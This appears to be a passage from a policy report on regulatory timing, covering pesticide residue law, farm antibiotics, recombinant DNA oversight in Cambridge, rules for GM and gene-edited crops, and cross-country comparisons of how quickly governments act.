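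The clause covered pesticides only when processing concentrated a residue, so that ketchup, for example, contained more of it than the raw tomatoes had. The law then treated the residue as an additive. For residues on the raw tomatoes, regulators could balance public health against the need for an adequate and affordable food supply (Mintzer and Osteen, 1997, *New Uniform Standards for Pesticide Residues in Food*). The campaign group EWG estimates in *The Nation's New Pesticide Law* that the clause affected perhaps 80 of the 8,000 food uses of pesticides.

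A zero-risk rule was workable in the 1950s because chemists could seldom measure residues much below one part per million, and anything they could not detect counted as zero. By the 1980s they could often detect parts per billion, and animal tests were identifying more chemicals as carcinogens. A food could therefore become illegal because instruments had improved, even though it was no more dangerous than before.

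The clause could also keep people exposed to greater dangers, because it blocked new pesticides with a tiny cancer risk while older and possibly worse ones stayed in use on raw food. FoodReview cites a National Academy of Sciences estimate that strict enforcement would remove only about 55% of the cancer risk from pesticide residues in the diet, because the rest came from foods that had no processed form.

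In 1988 the EPA tried to exempt pesticides whose cancer risk was negligible. A federal appeals court rejected this in 1992, in a case about four chemicals that the agency itself had classed as carcinogens. The EPA had argued only that the risk was trivial, and the summary of *Les v. Reilly* (1992) in Environmental Law Reporter shows that the statute left little room for that argument. The agency then agreed to phase out some fungicides. Food processors who depended on them asked Congress for relief, according to the Cato Institute.

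Congress passed the Food Quality Protection Act unanimously in 1996. It set one standard for pesticide residues in raw and processed food, "a reasonable certainty of no harm". EPA's *Highlights of the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996* adds that the agency now had to count exposure through drinking water and to other pesticides that act on the body in the same way. EPA also had to apply an extra tenfold safety margin for children unless good data showed that a smaller one was safe. Industry got rid of the zero-risk rule for pesticides, and health campaigners got a stricter rule for most foods.

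### Review deadlines

The 1996 Act also gave the EPA ten years to reassess all 9,721 existing tolerances, the legal limits for pesticide residues on particular foods, and required it to start with those that seemed most dangerous. Environmental groups sued to hold the agency to the timetable. By August 2006 the EPA had finished more than 99% of the reassessments and recommended revoking about 3,200 tolerances, a third of the total, although some of these were for uses that companies had already given up.

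The next round of reviews missed its deadline. Congress told the EPA to review all older pesticides by October 2022 and to repeat the review every 15 years. By then, the agency had made final decisions in 151 of 726 cases and interim ones in another 431, according to the National Law Review. Congress gave it four more years. In April 2026 the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group, counted roughly 150 final decisions, about the same as in 2022. A farm bill before Congress would move the deadline to 2031.

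Counting only final decisions somewhat understates what the EPA has done. Its interim decisions often restrict how farmers may use a pesticide, and the EPA reports that the reviews led to the cancellation of some or all uses in 120 cases. It blames the delays on the pandemic, late data from companies, lawsuits and its duty to check the effects on endangered species. But EPA (2022) confirmed that a pesticide can stay on the market while its review is overdue, so the delay does not hurt the manufacturer.

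Lawsuits by injured people can partly make up for slow reviews, as they sometimes have with medicines. They will help less with pesticides after a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026. The Court sided with the manufacturer Bayer and limited people's ability to sue over harm linked to pesticides, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump EPA Approves Two More ‘Forever Chemical’ Pesticides* (2026).

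### Nineteen years of argument over chlorpyrifos

Farmers have used the pesticide chlorpyrifos since 1965. In 2000 its makers agreed to end most household uses, after the EPA judged that those uses did not meet the new standard for protecting children. In 2007 environmental groups petitioned the agency to ban it on food as well. Some studies had linked exposure during pregnancy to problems in children's brain development.

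EPA's *Chlorpyrifos* records what happened next. The agency proposed revoking every tolerance in 2015, under President Obama. In March 2017, two months after President Trump took office, it rejected the petition, saying the science was unresolved. A federal appeals court in California ruled in April 2021 that the rejection was arbitrary and gave the EPA 90 days to revoke the tolerances or change them to safe levels. The agency revoked them all that August. In November 2023, a federal appeals court in the Midwest threw out the revocation because the EPA had not properly considered keeping tolerances for 11 crops it had identified as candidates in 2020.

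Both courts asked whether the EPA had followed the law and given good reasons, without deciding for themselves how dangerous chlorpyrifos is. Allowing it on only the 11 crops was an option because the law limits total exposure. The EPA had found in 2020 that residues in food were acceptable on their own, but that exposure through drinking water pushed the total over the limit if farmers kept every use. Fewer uses in fewer states could bring the total back under the limit.

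In December 2024 the agency proposed to keep the tolerances for only those 11 crops, including apples, soybeans and wheat. Agriculture Dive called this "somewhat symbolic", since manufacturers had already agreed to give up the other food uses. The proposal is not yet final, and the old tolerances remain in force until it is. In its *Frequently Asked Questions about the Current Status of Chlorpyrifos*, EPA promised an interim decision in 2026, 19 years after the petition. Five states, including California and New York, have already prohibited chlorpyrifos themselves.

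### How farm antibiotics breed resistance

In the late 1940s researchers found that small doses of antibiotics in feed made animals grow a few per cent faster. Farmers soon gave antibiotics to whole herds and flocks, including healthy animals.

A few bacteria in an animal's gut may already carry a gene that protects them from an antibiotic. The drug kills or slows the others, so the resistant ones make up a growing share of each generation. Suppose one bacterium in a million is resistant, and a low dose lets resistant bacteria multiply 5% more than the rest in each generation. They will make up half the population after about 280 generations, or roughly three months if the bacteria divide three times a day. The World Health Organization warned in 1997 that long exposure to low doses may select for resistance more strongly than a short course at full strength.

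Resistant bacteria reach people through meat, manure and direct contact with animals. Many of these bacteria can also pass resistance genes to other species. One patient's untreatable infection is very hard to trace to one farm, and doctors' prescribing causes much of the resistance found in hospitals. Farmers who wanted to keep using the drugs could therefore say, correctly, that nobody had measured their share of the harm.

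### Britain, Sweden and the European Union

Britain acted first. In 1969, a committee led by the biologist Michael Swann recommended that farmers should not use antibiotics important to human medicine, such as penicillin and the tetracyclines, to make animals grow faster. The government adopted the rule in 1971. But vets could still prescribe these drugs, and farmers could buy other growth promoters freely.

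The Swann approach depended on knowing which drugs mattered to doctors. Avoparcin seemed safe because nobody used it in people, but it is chemically similar to vancomycin, which became a last resort against some hospital infections. Bacteria that resist one usually resist the other. In 1994 Danish doctors used about 24 kilograms of vancomycin, while Danish farmers used about 24,000 kilograms of avoparcin.

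Sweden banned all antibiotic growth promoters in 1986, largely because its farmers, worried about losing consumers' trust, asked for the ban. More piglets fell ill at first, and vets prescribed more medicine until farmers improved hygiene and weaned piglets at a later age. By 1999, total antibiotic use in Swedish animals had fallen by about 55%.

The European Union banned the antibiotic growth promoter avoparcin in 1997 and four more in 1999. Pfizer challenged one of these bans, arguing that the science did not support it. An EU court upheld the ban in 2002 under the precautionary principle. The last antibiotic growth promoters became illegal in January 2006.

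### Forty years from proposal to phase-out in America

Swann's report also prompted the FDA to set up a task force. In 1973 the agency told manufacturers to show that antibiotics in feed were safe, and in 1977 it proposed to withdraw penicillin from animal feed, along with most low-dose uses of tetracyclines. The plan stalled after farm industry protests (Public Radio Tulsa, 2011). Before the FDA could hold a hearing, Congress told it to wait for more research.

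In 1980 the National Academy of Sciences reported that the existing data neither proved nor disproved that farm antibiotics endangered people, and that the studies needed to measure the danger might be impossible. A second review in the late 1980s found plenty of indirect evidence but no conclusive proof. Congress had in effect shifted the burden of proof from the manufacturers to the FDA, and then asked for proof that might be unobtainable.

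The FDA left the 1977 proposals open for 34 years, then withdrew them in December 2011, seven months after campaigners sued it for failing to act. The agency said it was still concerned about resistance, but that withdrawing old approvals drug by drug would take many years and a lot of money. It had some reason to think so, since it had taken almost five years to remove a single class of antibiotics, the fluoroquinolones, from poultry.

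The FDA instead asked companies to voluntarily remove growth promotion from the labels of drugs that matter in human medicine. All the manufacturers agreed, and the phase-out was complete in January 2017. The change was binding on farmers, because American law forbids them to put a drug in feed for a purpose not on its label. Farmers also needed a vet's authorisation to use these drugs in feed, but vets could still authorise their use to prevent disease in healthy animals.

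### What happened to use and resistance

Denmark ended the use of antibiotics to promote growth in stages between 1995 and 1999. Frank Aarestrup and colleagues later calculated that antibiotic use per kilogram of pig produced fell from 100.4 milligrams in 1992 to 48.9 in 2008. The number of pigs raised per sow rose over the same period, so the ban evidently did not ruin the industry, although treatment of sick piglets increased after it. In 2010 the government began warning the farms that used the most antibiotics, and use in pigs fell by about a quarter within two years.

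Resistance fell too, though not always quickly. In Danish chickens, the share of one common gut bacterium that resisted avoparcin dropped from 72.7% in 1995, when Denmark banned the drug, to 5.8% in 2000. In pigs it stayed at about 20% for two years. Aarestrup's team found that the pigs' bacteria carried the gene for avoparcin resistance next to a gene for resistance to another growth promoter, tylosin, which farmers were still using. After farmers cut back on tylosin, avoparcin resistance in pigs fell to 6%.

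In the United States, sales of medically important antibiotics for farm animals fell by 43%, from 9.7 million kilograms in 2015 to 5.6 million in 2017. Some of that decline was probably due to restaurant chains and poultry companies that had voluntarily promised to cut antibiotics. Sales have since risen above 6 million kilograms.

The American evidence on resistance is more discouraging. When the FDA banned fluoroquinolones in poultry in 2005, about a fifth of *Campylobacter* samples from human patients were resistant to them, and by 2017 more than a quarter were. Some of those patients had caught the infection abroad. But laboratory work has shown that resistant *Campylobacter* can do as well in chickens as ordinary strains, or better, even without the drug. In that case, a ban removes the cause of the resistance without reversing it, so acting early matters far more than it did with avoparcin.

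### Who has to act on the evidence

Denmark could see what its bans achieved because it set up a national programme to monitor antibiotic resistance in 1995. It also records which farm receives each prescription, so officials knew whom to warn. The United States publishes how much companies sell but has no comparable record of what each farm uses. Monitoring is easiest to start before a product is widely used. Researchers studying whether AI tutors gradually weaken students' skills, for example, will need measurements from before most students had one. Otherwise they will have difficulty finding students to compare, just as Ruckelshaus had difficulty finding people who had not been exposed to DDT.

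Review deadlines help only if missing one has consequences. Congress could let a pesticide's approval lapse when its review is late, but farmers would lose safe products whenever the EPA was short-staffed. Charging manufacturers for overdue reviews might be a better compromise, provided the money paid for more reviewers.

Someone also has to be responsible for acting on the findings and free to do so. Four committees had recommended phasing out DDT before a court forced the government to act. In 1977 the FDA had the evidence and the legal authority to restrict farm antibiotics, but Congress stopped it. More monitoring would not have changed that, because the farmers who stood to lose were organised, while the patients who would later catch resistant infections did not yet know they would be affected.

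## Genetic engineering and genetically modified crops

Restrictions on genetic engineering came before its wide use, whereas DDT and farm antibiotics were in wide use long before governments restricted them. Biologists halted some of their own experiments in 1974, when the technique was about a year old and had hurt nobody. The United States and the European Community both had rules for modified crops before farmers could buy any. This history is therefore useful for examining the drawbacks of early rules and whether governments can loosen them when a danger turns out to be smaller than people feared.

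### A pause before any accident

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists have assembled from more than one source. In 1973 American researchers spliced a foreign gene into a small ring of DNA and put the ring into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which then copied the gene each time it divided. Ordinary strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut.

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into the bacterium *E. coli*. The virus causes tumours in hamsters, and colleagues asked him what would happen if the bacteria got out and settled in people's intestines. He put the experiment off. Others feared that someone would make a dangerous germ resistant to antibiotics. Nobody knew how likely any of this was. But bacteria multiply, so even a small leak might grow, and the work needed only an ordinary laboratory, often in the middle of a city.

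In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to pause two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other gave them DNA from animal viruses. Scientists largely complied, partly because few laboratories could yet do such work and most of those depended on public funders.

About 140 people, nearly all of them life scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. They agreed to match the strength of containment to each experiment's estimated hazard, and not to do a few experiments for which no containment seemed good enough. The organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda.

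The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976. Physical containment ranged from P1, an ordinary laboratory where staff worked carefully, to P4, a sealed laboratory with airlocks. At P3, air could flow into the room but not out into the corridor. Biological containment meant using bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. At the grade called EK2, no more than one bacterium in 100 million should be able to preserve the foreign DNA in natural conditions. Stronger containment of one kind could partly make up for weaker containment of the other. DNA from primates, which seemed most likely to carry viruses that infect people, required either a P4 laboratory with EK2 bacteria or a P3 laboratory with a more thoroughly tested strain.

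These levels were based on guesses, which evidence soon suggested were too high. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was too weak to cause an epidemic. Two years later, NIH scientists reported that they had put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and exposed mice to them. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments.

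Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978 to make the NIH guidelines binding on everyone, including companies. Biologists lobbied against the bills, the new evidence weakened the case for them, and none passed. The guidelines therefore bound only federally funded scientists, but the NIH could revise them without a new statute. If Congress had written the 1976 containment levels into law, it might have needed decades to remove them, as it did with the Delaney clause on cancer-causing additives.

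Recombinant DNA also fits the "lab learning" assumption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model unusually well. Scientists could find out whether the bacteria were dangerous while keeping them contained, so a pause of a year or two produced useful information with only a modest sacrifice.

### Nine residents of Cambridge

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and some of its scientists objected, including the Nobel laureate George Wald. Mayor Alfred Vellucci called a public hearing for June 23, 1976, the day the NIH released its guidelines. After a second hearing on July 7, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council also voted to set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board.

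The city manager, James Sullivan, had to choose the members. He explained in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976) that he had decided against mixing supporters and opponents with a few neutral people, because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He also rejected a panel of biologists, because the dispute was among biologists and he doubted he could find any without a settled view.

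Sullivan instead appointed nine residents from different parts of the city. They were the health commissioner, an infectious disease doctor, a public health nurse, a nun from a Catholic hospital, a structural engineer, a scholar of urban policy, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company, a former city councillor, and a former mayor, Daniel Hayes, who became the board's chair. None of them had done research in biology, according to Cambridge Day.

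The board had to answer a narrow question, whether P3 experiments might harm public health in the city. It could hire consultants, see laboratory designs and ask for reports from the universities' safety committees. It met twice a week for about four months and ran its hearings much like a jury trial, with arguments from both sides. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, followed by 25 hours of deliberation. Phillip Sharp, a biologist who hosted the board at MIT, recalls in *From Controversy to Cure* that "we built a relationship".

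In December the board unanimously recommended allowing the research under somewhat stricter rules than the NIH's. Vellucci still wanted a complete ban. Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that Vellucci's amendment failed and that he then joined the other eight councillors in voting for the board's proposals on February 7, 1977.

The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) extended the NIH guidelines to every recombinant DNA experiment in the city, regardless of who funded it. P3 experiments had to use bacteria of at least EK2 grade, and experiments the NIH considered more hazardous were illegal. Laboratories had to write a safety manual, train all their staff, check that their bacteria were a pure strain and test the altered bacteria for resistance to common antibiotics. They also had to look for escaped bacteria in their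 workers' intestines, as far as the technology allowed, and report unusual illnesses to the city.

The ordinance also gave outsiders a role in oversight. Each university's safety committee had to include laboratory technicians and at least one local person with no ties to the institution, subject to the city's approval. A new city committee would review every proposal, inspect laboratories and give staff a way to report violations. If the NIH lowered the containment level required for an experiment, this committee had to approve the change before it applied in Cambridge. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close their laboratories, which was probably the more serious threat.

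The council brought the board back in November 1980 to consider commercial manufacturing, as McKibben (1980) reported in *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*. The city adopted rules for companies the next year. Biogen, which Sharp had helped found, soon opened laboratories there, and so many other companies followed that Cambridge was nicknamed "Genetown".

### How much did the public review achieve?

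The historians Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser argue in Issues in Science and Technology that Asilomar gets too much credit. They see the biologists' self-policing as a small part of a longer negotiation with the public, which built the trust that allowed the biotechnology industry to thrive.

They are persuasive about trust. According to The Harvard Crimson, both Wald, who had opposed the research, and the biochemist Matthew Meselson, who had supported it, praised the board's work. The public process also dealt with a problem the scientists had left open, because the city could bind private companies and neither Asilomar nor the NIH could.

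The scientists, though, contributed more to the content of the rules than Aidinoff and Kaiser's account suggests. The board took its whole containment scheme from the NIH, which had taken it from Asilomar, and then added to it. Nine people with no research experience could hardly have devised it in four months. The scientists had also stopped the most worrying experiments two years before the city council's first vote.

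The claim about industry is the weakest part, because nobody knows how Cambridge would have developed without the review. The city already had Harvard and MIT, whose scientists founded many of the companies. Genentech built a comparable industry around South San Francisco without a citizens' board like Cambridge's. Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Bloomington, Indiana, held local reviews but did not become centres on that scale. Cambridge does show that strict local rules do not necessarily drive an industry away.

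Cambridge was also lucky that the bacteria proved much safer than people had feared. Nobody therefore found out whether the city's inspections would have caught a dangerous leak. The board also never had to refuse anything that Harvard or MIT badly wanted to do.

### American products and European processes

By the mid-1980s companies were ready to test modified plants outdoors, where containment levels were no help. The White House's Coordinated Framework of 1986 divided regulation among three agencies under existing laws. The Department of Agriculture would handle threats to other plants, the Environmental Protection Agency would handle pesticides (including those produced by the plants themselves), and the Food and Drug Administration would handle food. Because Congress did not need to pass new laws, the system was ready years before the first modified food, a slow-softening tomato, went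 on sale in 1994.

The existing laws were a poor fit for genetically modified plants. The Department of Agriculture could regulate "plant pests", so in 1987 its Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) required permits for modified plants that developers had made with material from a pest. The rule covered most modified plants, because the usual method used a bacterium that causes tumours in plants. Developers could avoid it by shooting the new genes in with a gas-powered gun. In 2011 the department confirmed that it had no authority over a lawn grass modified in this way to survive weedkiller, although a hardy grass could easily become a weed.

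The framework also failed to prevent contamination. In 2006 traces of an unapproved modified rice turned up in the American long-grain crop. Nobody fell ill, but foreign customers stopped buying, and Bayer, which owned the variety, later agreed to pay farmers $750 million. The Department of Agriculture's rule depended partly on how a plant was made, although people usually describe American rules as covering products and European ones as covering processes.

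The European Community passed a law specifically for genetically modified organisms in 1990, and the EU replaced it with a stricter one in 2001. Developers needed authorisation for any organism whose genes they had altered in a way that does not happen naturally, whatever the new trait. Breeders who used radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations in a plant's DNA were exempt, on the grounds that breeders had done so safely for decades.

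The European system then stopped working. In 1996 the British government admitted, after years of reassurance, that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected cattle, and trust in official advice about food collapsed. From October 1998 to May 2004, the EU approved no new modified crops. Several governments said they would block approvals, and applications went unanswered, although no parliament had voted for a moratorium.

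The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization. In 2006 its panel found that the EU had caused "undue delay" in handling applications for approval of genetically modified products, and that bans by six member states were not based on proper risk assessments. The panel did not decide whether modified food was safe or challenge the EU's right to require approval before sale.

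Europe now imports large amounts of modified maize and soya, mostly for animal feed, but grows very little. A 2015 law lets member states ban cultivation without showing that a crop is dangerous, and more than half did so. A farmer who had planted modified maize despite Italy's ban challenged the arrangement. The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld both the ban and the procedure behind it, which relies on the seed company not objecting (*Member States may under certain conditions prohibit the cultivation of genetically modified*, 2026).

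### Health, harvests and Golden Rice

North Americans ate genetically modified food for 20 years while western Europeans mostly avoided it, which gave researchers a rough natural experiment. A committee of the US National Academies reviewed about 900 studies and reported in 2016 that it had found no substantiated evidence that the modified crops on sale were riskier to health than conventional ones. Rates of cancer, obesity, kidney disease, coeliac disease and food allergies had not diverged between the two regions in a way that matched the consumption of modified food.

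A comparison like this could miss a small effect, much as a rise in heart attacks among Vioxx patients was hard to notice. It also covers only crops people had eaten. But it is good evidence against the large harms campaigners predicted in the 1990s.

The committee was less enthusiastic about the benefits than the industry was. It found that insect-resistant crops had reduced losses and insecticide use, but it found no sign that American yields had grown faster overall since modified crops arrived. Weeds that resist the main weedkiller had also become a serious problem for farmers. A more favourable 2014 meta-analysis by Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim found that adopting modified crops had, on average, raised yields by 22% and cut pesticide use by 37%, with larger gains in developing countries than in rich ones.

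Golden Rice is the best-known example of the harm that delay might have caused. Swiss and German scientists announced in 2000 that they had made rice produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds hundreds of thousands of children a year, and many of them die.

In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life because of a decade's delay in approving Golden Rice. Their model, like the economic models of AI, gives waiting a value when a decision is irreversible. They calculated that if the delay was rational, the government must have valued the supposed risks and political trouble of approval at no less than $199 million a year, which is an estimate of its unspoken worries and not of actual damage.

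The estimate assumes that farmers could have grown the rice from the early 2000s, which is doubtful. The first version contained too little beta-carotene to help much, and scientists did not produce a version with up to 23 times as much until 2005. In 2014 the International Rice Research Institute reported that its Golden Rice had yielded less than local varieties in trials. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover argue that these problems, rather than protesters, explain most of the delay. Governments also had other remedies. Without Golden Rice, the share of young children in the Philippines who lacked vitamin A fell from about 40% in 2003 to 15% in 2008.

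However, breeders need field trials to fix a poor variety, and regulators made those trials slow and expensive. Protesters destroyed one Golden Rice trial in the Philippines in 2013. The country approved the rice for planting in 2021, but an appeals court revoked the permit in 2024 because it considered the safety evidence unsettled. The number of years of life lost to the delay in India is probably well below 1.4 million, but it is unlikely to be zero. Any loss also fell on Asian families who had no vote in the European countries where much of the opposition began.

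### Twenty years to revise an American rule

Congress gave the Department of Agriculture wider powers over harmful weeds in 2000, and in January 2004 the department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) announced that it would update its crop rules to use them. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Summary Judgment* (2024) describes two failed attempts to do so. APHIS proposed a rule in 2008, received more than 88,000 comments and abandoned the proposal in 2015. It proposed another in January 2017, received 203 comments and withdrew it within ten months.

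A third attempt became final in 2020. It exempted plants that conventional breeding could have produced, and based regulation of other plants on the new trait instead of the method used to create it. But it left out APHIS's powers over weeds. In December 2024 the court struck the rule down. The judge accepted that the law did not require APHIS to use those powers on modified crops. But he objected that the agency had called its existing approach inadequate in 2017, then kept it in 2020 without explaining why the earlier concerns no longer mattered.

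The decision restored the older rules. According to APHIS's *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations*, the agency reopened its old procedures between January and March 2025. A company can again ask APHIS to declare a crop unregulated by showing that the crop poses no pest risk. *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn* (Bergeson, 2026) describes one such request from November. In February 2026 APHIS outlined a more modest reform, under which developers would not need a new review each time they put the same trait into a crop.

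The department may go much further. In USDA's *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026), published in May, officials wrote that decades of reviews had revealed no distinct pest risk from genetic engineering, and asked whether the rules should still treat modified plants differently. If the department drops the distinction, it will have to explain its decision better than it did in 2020.

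### Europe makes room for gene editing

Gene editing, which became practical in 2012 with a tool called CRISPR, can change a few letters of a plant's DNA without adding any from another species. In July 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that edited plants fell under the 2001 law. Breeders therefore needed authorisation for a plant with a single planned change, but not for one with thousands of random mutations caused by radiation.

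The European Commission acknowledges that science "outpaced" the old law. It proposed a new one in July 2023. In the spring of 2026, six countries voted against the text and three, including Germany, abstained, according to the Council of the European Union. Parliament approved the text without changes on June 17. The law came into force on July 16, 2026, but will apply only from July 2028, ten years after the court's ruling.

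Under the new law, edited plants fall into two categories. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) describes category 1 as plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could have produced. These plants are exempt from most of the old rules once officials have verified their status. Plants that tolerate weedkillers or make a known insecticide cannot qualify for category 1. All other edited plants fall into category 2. They still need a risk assessment, authorisation and labels, and member states may ban their cultivation. Organic farmers may not use plants from either category.

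Scientists disagree about whether the line is in the right place. In DW's *CRISPR gene-editing for crops* (2026), the geneticist Michael Antoniou warns that editing can cause hundreds or thousands of unintended changes and says developers should have to look for them. The biologist Detlef Weigel replies that older methods of causing mutations are often less predictable. The campaign group Testbiotech's *Carte blanche for a disruptive technology* (2026) calls the limit of 20 genetic changes arbitrary and estimates that over 90% of edited plants could avoid a mandatory environmental assessment. The number of changes is a crude measure of risk, since one change can matter more than 20 others.

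Slovakia has asked the EU's highest court to annul the law, and a group of German organic breeders has brought a separate case, according to GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*. Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, says there is no evidence for the assurance that people need not worry (TASR's *PM Fico*).

### A failure to keep pace, or a choice?

Critics of Europe's rules can point out that the feared harm to health never appeared, and that the EU imported crops for animal feed while barring its own farmers from growing them. Qaim, an agricultural economist, blames activists for persuading the public that the crops were dangerous. The EU also neglected to check whether its caution was still justified. According to Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026), the European consumers' federation suggested in 1992 that a faster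 procedure could follow once regulators had gained experience. The Commission never delivered the reports on the 2001 law that would have recorded that experience.

Defenders of Europe's policy can answer that safety was only one of the issues. The first modified crops mostly helped farmers control weeds and insects, and offered shoppers in well-fed countries very little. Voters could reasonably decide that these benefits did not justify more patents on seeds, more power for a few companies or the risk of contaminating a neighbour's organic crop. Refusing a crop was also easier to reverse than approving one. The EU can authorise a crop later, as it is now doing, but the rice contamination of 2006 shows how hard it is to keep modified plants separate once they are in the fields.

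The second argument fits the 2015 law well, because elected governments chose openly and countries that wanted modified maize, such as Spain, could keep growing it. It fits the moratorium badly, because EU law entitled applicants to a decision and ministers avoided responsibility by not making one, even if voters in several countries probably approved. The years after 2018 look most like a plain failure to keep pace, because the rules depended on a distinction between old and new methods that the Commission itself no longer thought sensible.

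The new law may correct that mistake but leave people who still want to avoid edited food worse off. For category 1 plants, the EU requires labels only on seeds and other planting material. VLOG (2026), a German association for food made without genetic engineering, commissioned a survey in which 69% of consumers said it was important to be able to tell whether food comes from edited plants. In 2024 researchers at the University of Bayreuth convened a citizens' jury, which agreed after much argument that ingredient lists should name edited plants separately from older modified ones.

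One reason is that no laboratory test can reliably tell an edited plant from one that mutated naturally. But inspectors cannot identify organic food by laboratory tests alone either, and its label depends largely on records that follow the crop from the farm. Similar records for edited crops could begin with seed labels. This system would add to the price of food, and many shoppers might ignore the labels, but those who object to gene editing could avoid it without a ban.

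## Comparisons across many technologies and countries

The United States required licences for nuclear power stations before any company had built one, but took 40 years to stop farmers from using medically important antibiotics to fatten healthy animals. The history of one technology therefore cannot show whether a country generally regulates quickly. Researchers have tried to find out by comparing many countries or many technologies.

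### Six rules around the world

Coad, Biggi and Giuliani (2021), in *Asbestos, leaded petrol, and other aberrations*, recorded when countries banned leaded petrol, asbestos, DDT, smoking in public places and plastic bags, and when they required drivers to wear seat belts. Countries that were early with one rule were not reliably early with the others. Richer countries were often no quicker than poorer ones.

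The countries that pioneered restrictions on harmful products have little in common. Communist Hungary banned DDT in 1968, four years before the United States. Iceland banned most asbestos in 1983. Bangladesh became the first country to ban thin plastic bags in 2002, after the bags had blocked drains during floods. In 2004 Ireland became the first to ban smoking in enclosed workplaces, including pubs.

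Japan was the first country to ban leaded petrol, in 1986, according to Our World in Data. Algeria was the last to stop using it, in 2021, according to the United Nations Environment Programme. The gap is 35 years, or 41 if the Japanese ban dates from 1980, as National Geographic reports. Japanese refiners removed lead from ordinary petrol years before they removed it from premium, so the date depends on whether a ban has to cover both. Which ban came first also depends on whether state and local governments count. New York City banned leaded petrol for more than three years in the 1920s, as did many American states and towns, according to the Library of Congress (2022).

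Japan moved early partly because of a scare about lead poisoning at a busy Tokyo crossing. But according to the Library of Congress, the industry ministry and the carmakers already had a motive to get rid of lead, which ruins the catalytic converters that carmakers needed to meet exhaust limits. New Zealand, also a rich country, began reducing lead only in 1986, 14 years after the American environmental regulator's first moves. An industry's own reasons to change may matter more than a country's wealth.

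Asbestos is harder to date, and a dataset with one year per country has to leave out most of its history. Large-scale mining began in 1879, and reports of serious disease appeared within about 20 years, according to the European Environment Agency's *Asbestos*. The International Ban Asbestos Secretariat's *Chronology of Asbestos Bans and Restrictions* records that the United States banned most asbestos products in 1989, but a court overturned most of the ban two years later. The government did not ban chrysotile, the last type still imported, until 2024.

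The main findings of Coad and colleagues concern wealth and consistency. They do not settle whether democracies regulate faster, but they limit how much of the variation in speed democracy could explain. Suppose democracy accounted for half of the variation in how early countries adopted each rule, and nothing else affected more than one rule. The correlation between countries' speeds on any two rules would then be about 0.5. If democracy accounted for a tenth, the correlation would be about 0.1. Coad and colleagues found a weak relationship between speeds on different rules, which suggests that no lasting national trait sets the pace for all of them, although a trait could still speed up some rules and slow down others.

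The choice of products is also biased, because the dataset includes only those that many governments eventually restricted. It contains no harmless products, so a country that immediately banned every new product would get an excellent score.

### Are autocracies faster?

In 2006 most of the countries still using leaded petrol were poor, authoritarian or recovering from war. LEAD Action News' *Democracy and the Elimination of Leaded Petrol in 2006* (2011) gives democracy scores for 18 places still using it, including Algeria, Iraq, North Korea and Yemen, and none was an established democracy. Weak accountability probably did help leaded petrol survive. In 2010 Innospec, which made the lead additive, admitted bribing Iraqi officials to keep buying it. But the list covers only the last places to stop, so it doesn't show that voters got rid of lead elsewhere. China stopped selling leaded petrol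 in 2000, the same year as most of the European Union.

China's legislature is slower than its reputation suggests. The political scientist Rory Truex found that 48% of Chinese laws missed the period set for them in official plans, and that about 12% took more than ten years to pass, according to Marginal Revolution's *Authoritarian gridlock* (2018). He links delay to divisions among the rulers and progress to sudden public attention. China passed its Food Safety Law, one of his cases, in 2009, a few months after contaminated milk had killed at least six babies. The United States similarly passed a stricter drug law in 1938, after the sulfanilamide deaths of 1937.

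Covid-19 gave researchers a better comparison because almost every government faced the same threat within weeks, but the results conflict. Piazza and Stronko (2020), in *Democrats, Authoritarians, and the Coronavirus*, found that authoritarian governments reached their strictest policies faster. That measure is a little unfair, because it makes a government that acted at once and then kept tightening its rules look slow. *Regimes, leaders, and lockdowns* (2025), which covers 188 countries, concludes that democracies imposed lockdowns faster.

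Schmotz and Tansey (2023), in *Do institutions matter in a crisis*, looked at 11 kinds of measure in 186 countries, from school closures to income support. They found no sign that democracies were slower to restrict freedom or quicker to spend money, though they had expected both. This held however they defined democracy. Their method estimates, at each point in time, how likely a government that has not yet acted is to act, so it can include governments that never acted.

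None of this closely matches regulating a technology. Presidents and ministers ordered lockdowns under emergency powers, and an early lockdown was not necessarily a wise one. Climate policy tests governments over a longer period. Bättig and Bernauer's *National Institutions and Global Public Goods*, which used data on 185 countries from 1990 to 2004, found that democracies made stronger political commitments, but democracy's effect on emissions was much less clear. Overall, the evidence gives little support to the idea that autocracies regulate faster than democracies, and not much more to the opposite view.

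### When to start the clock

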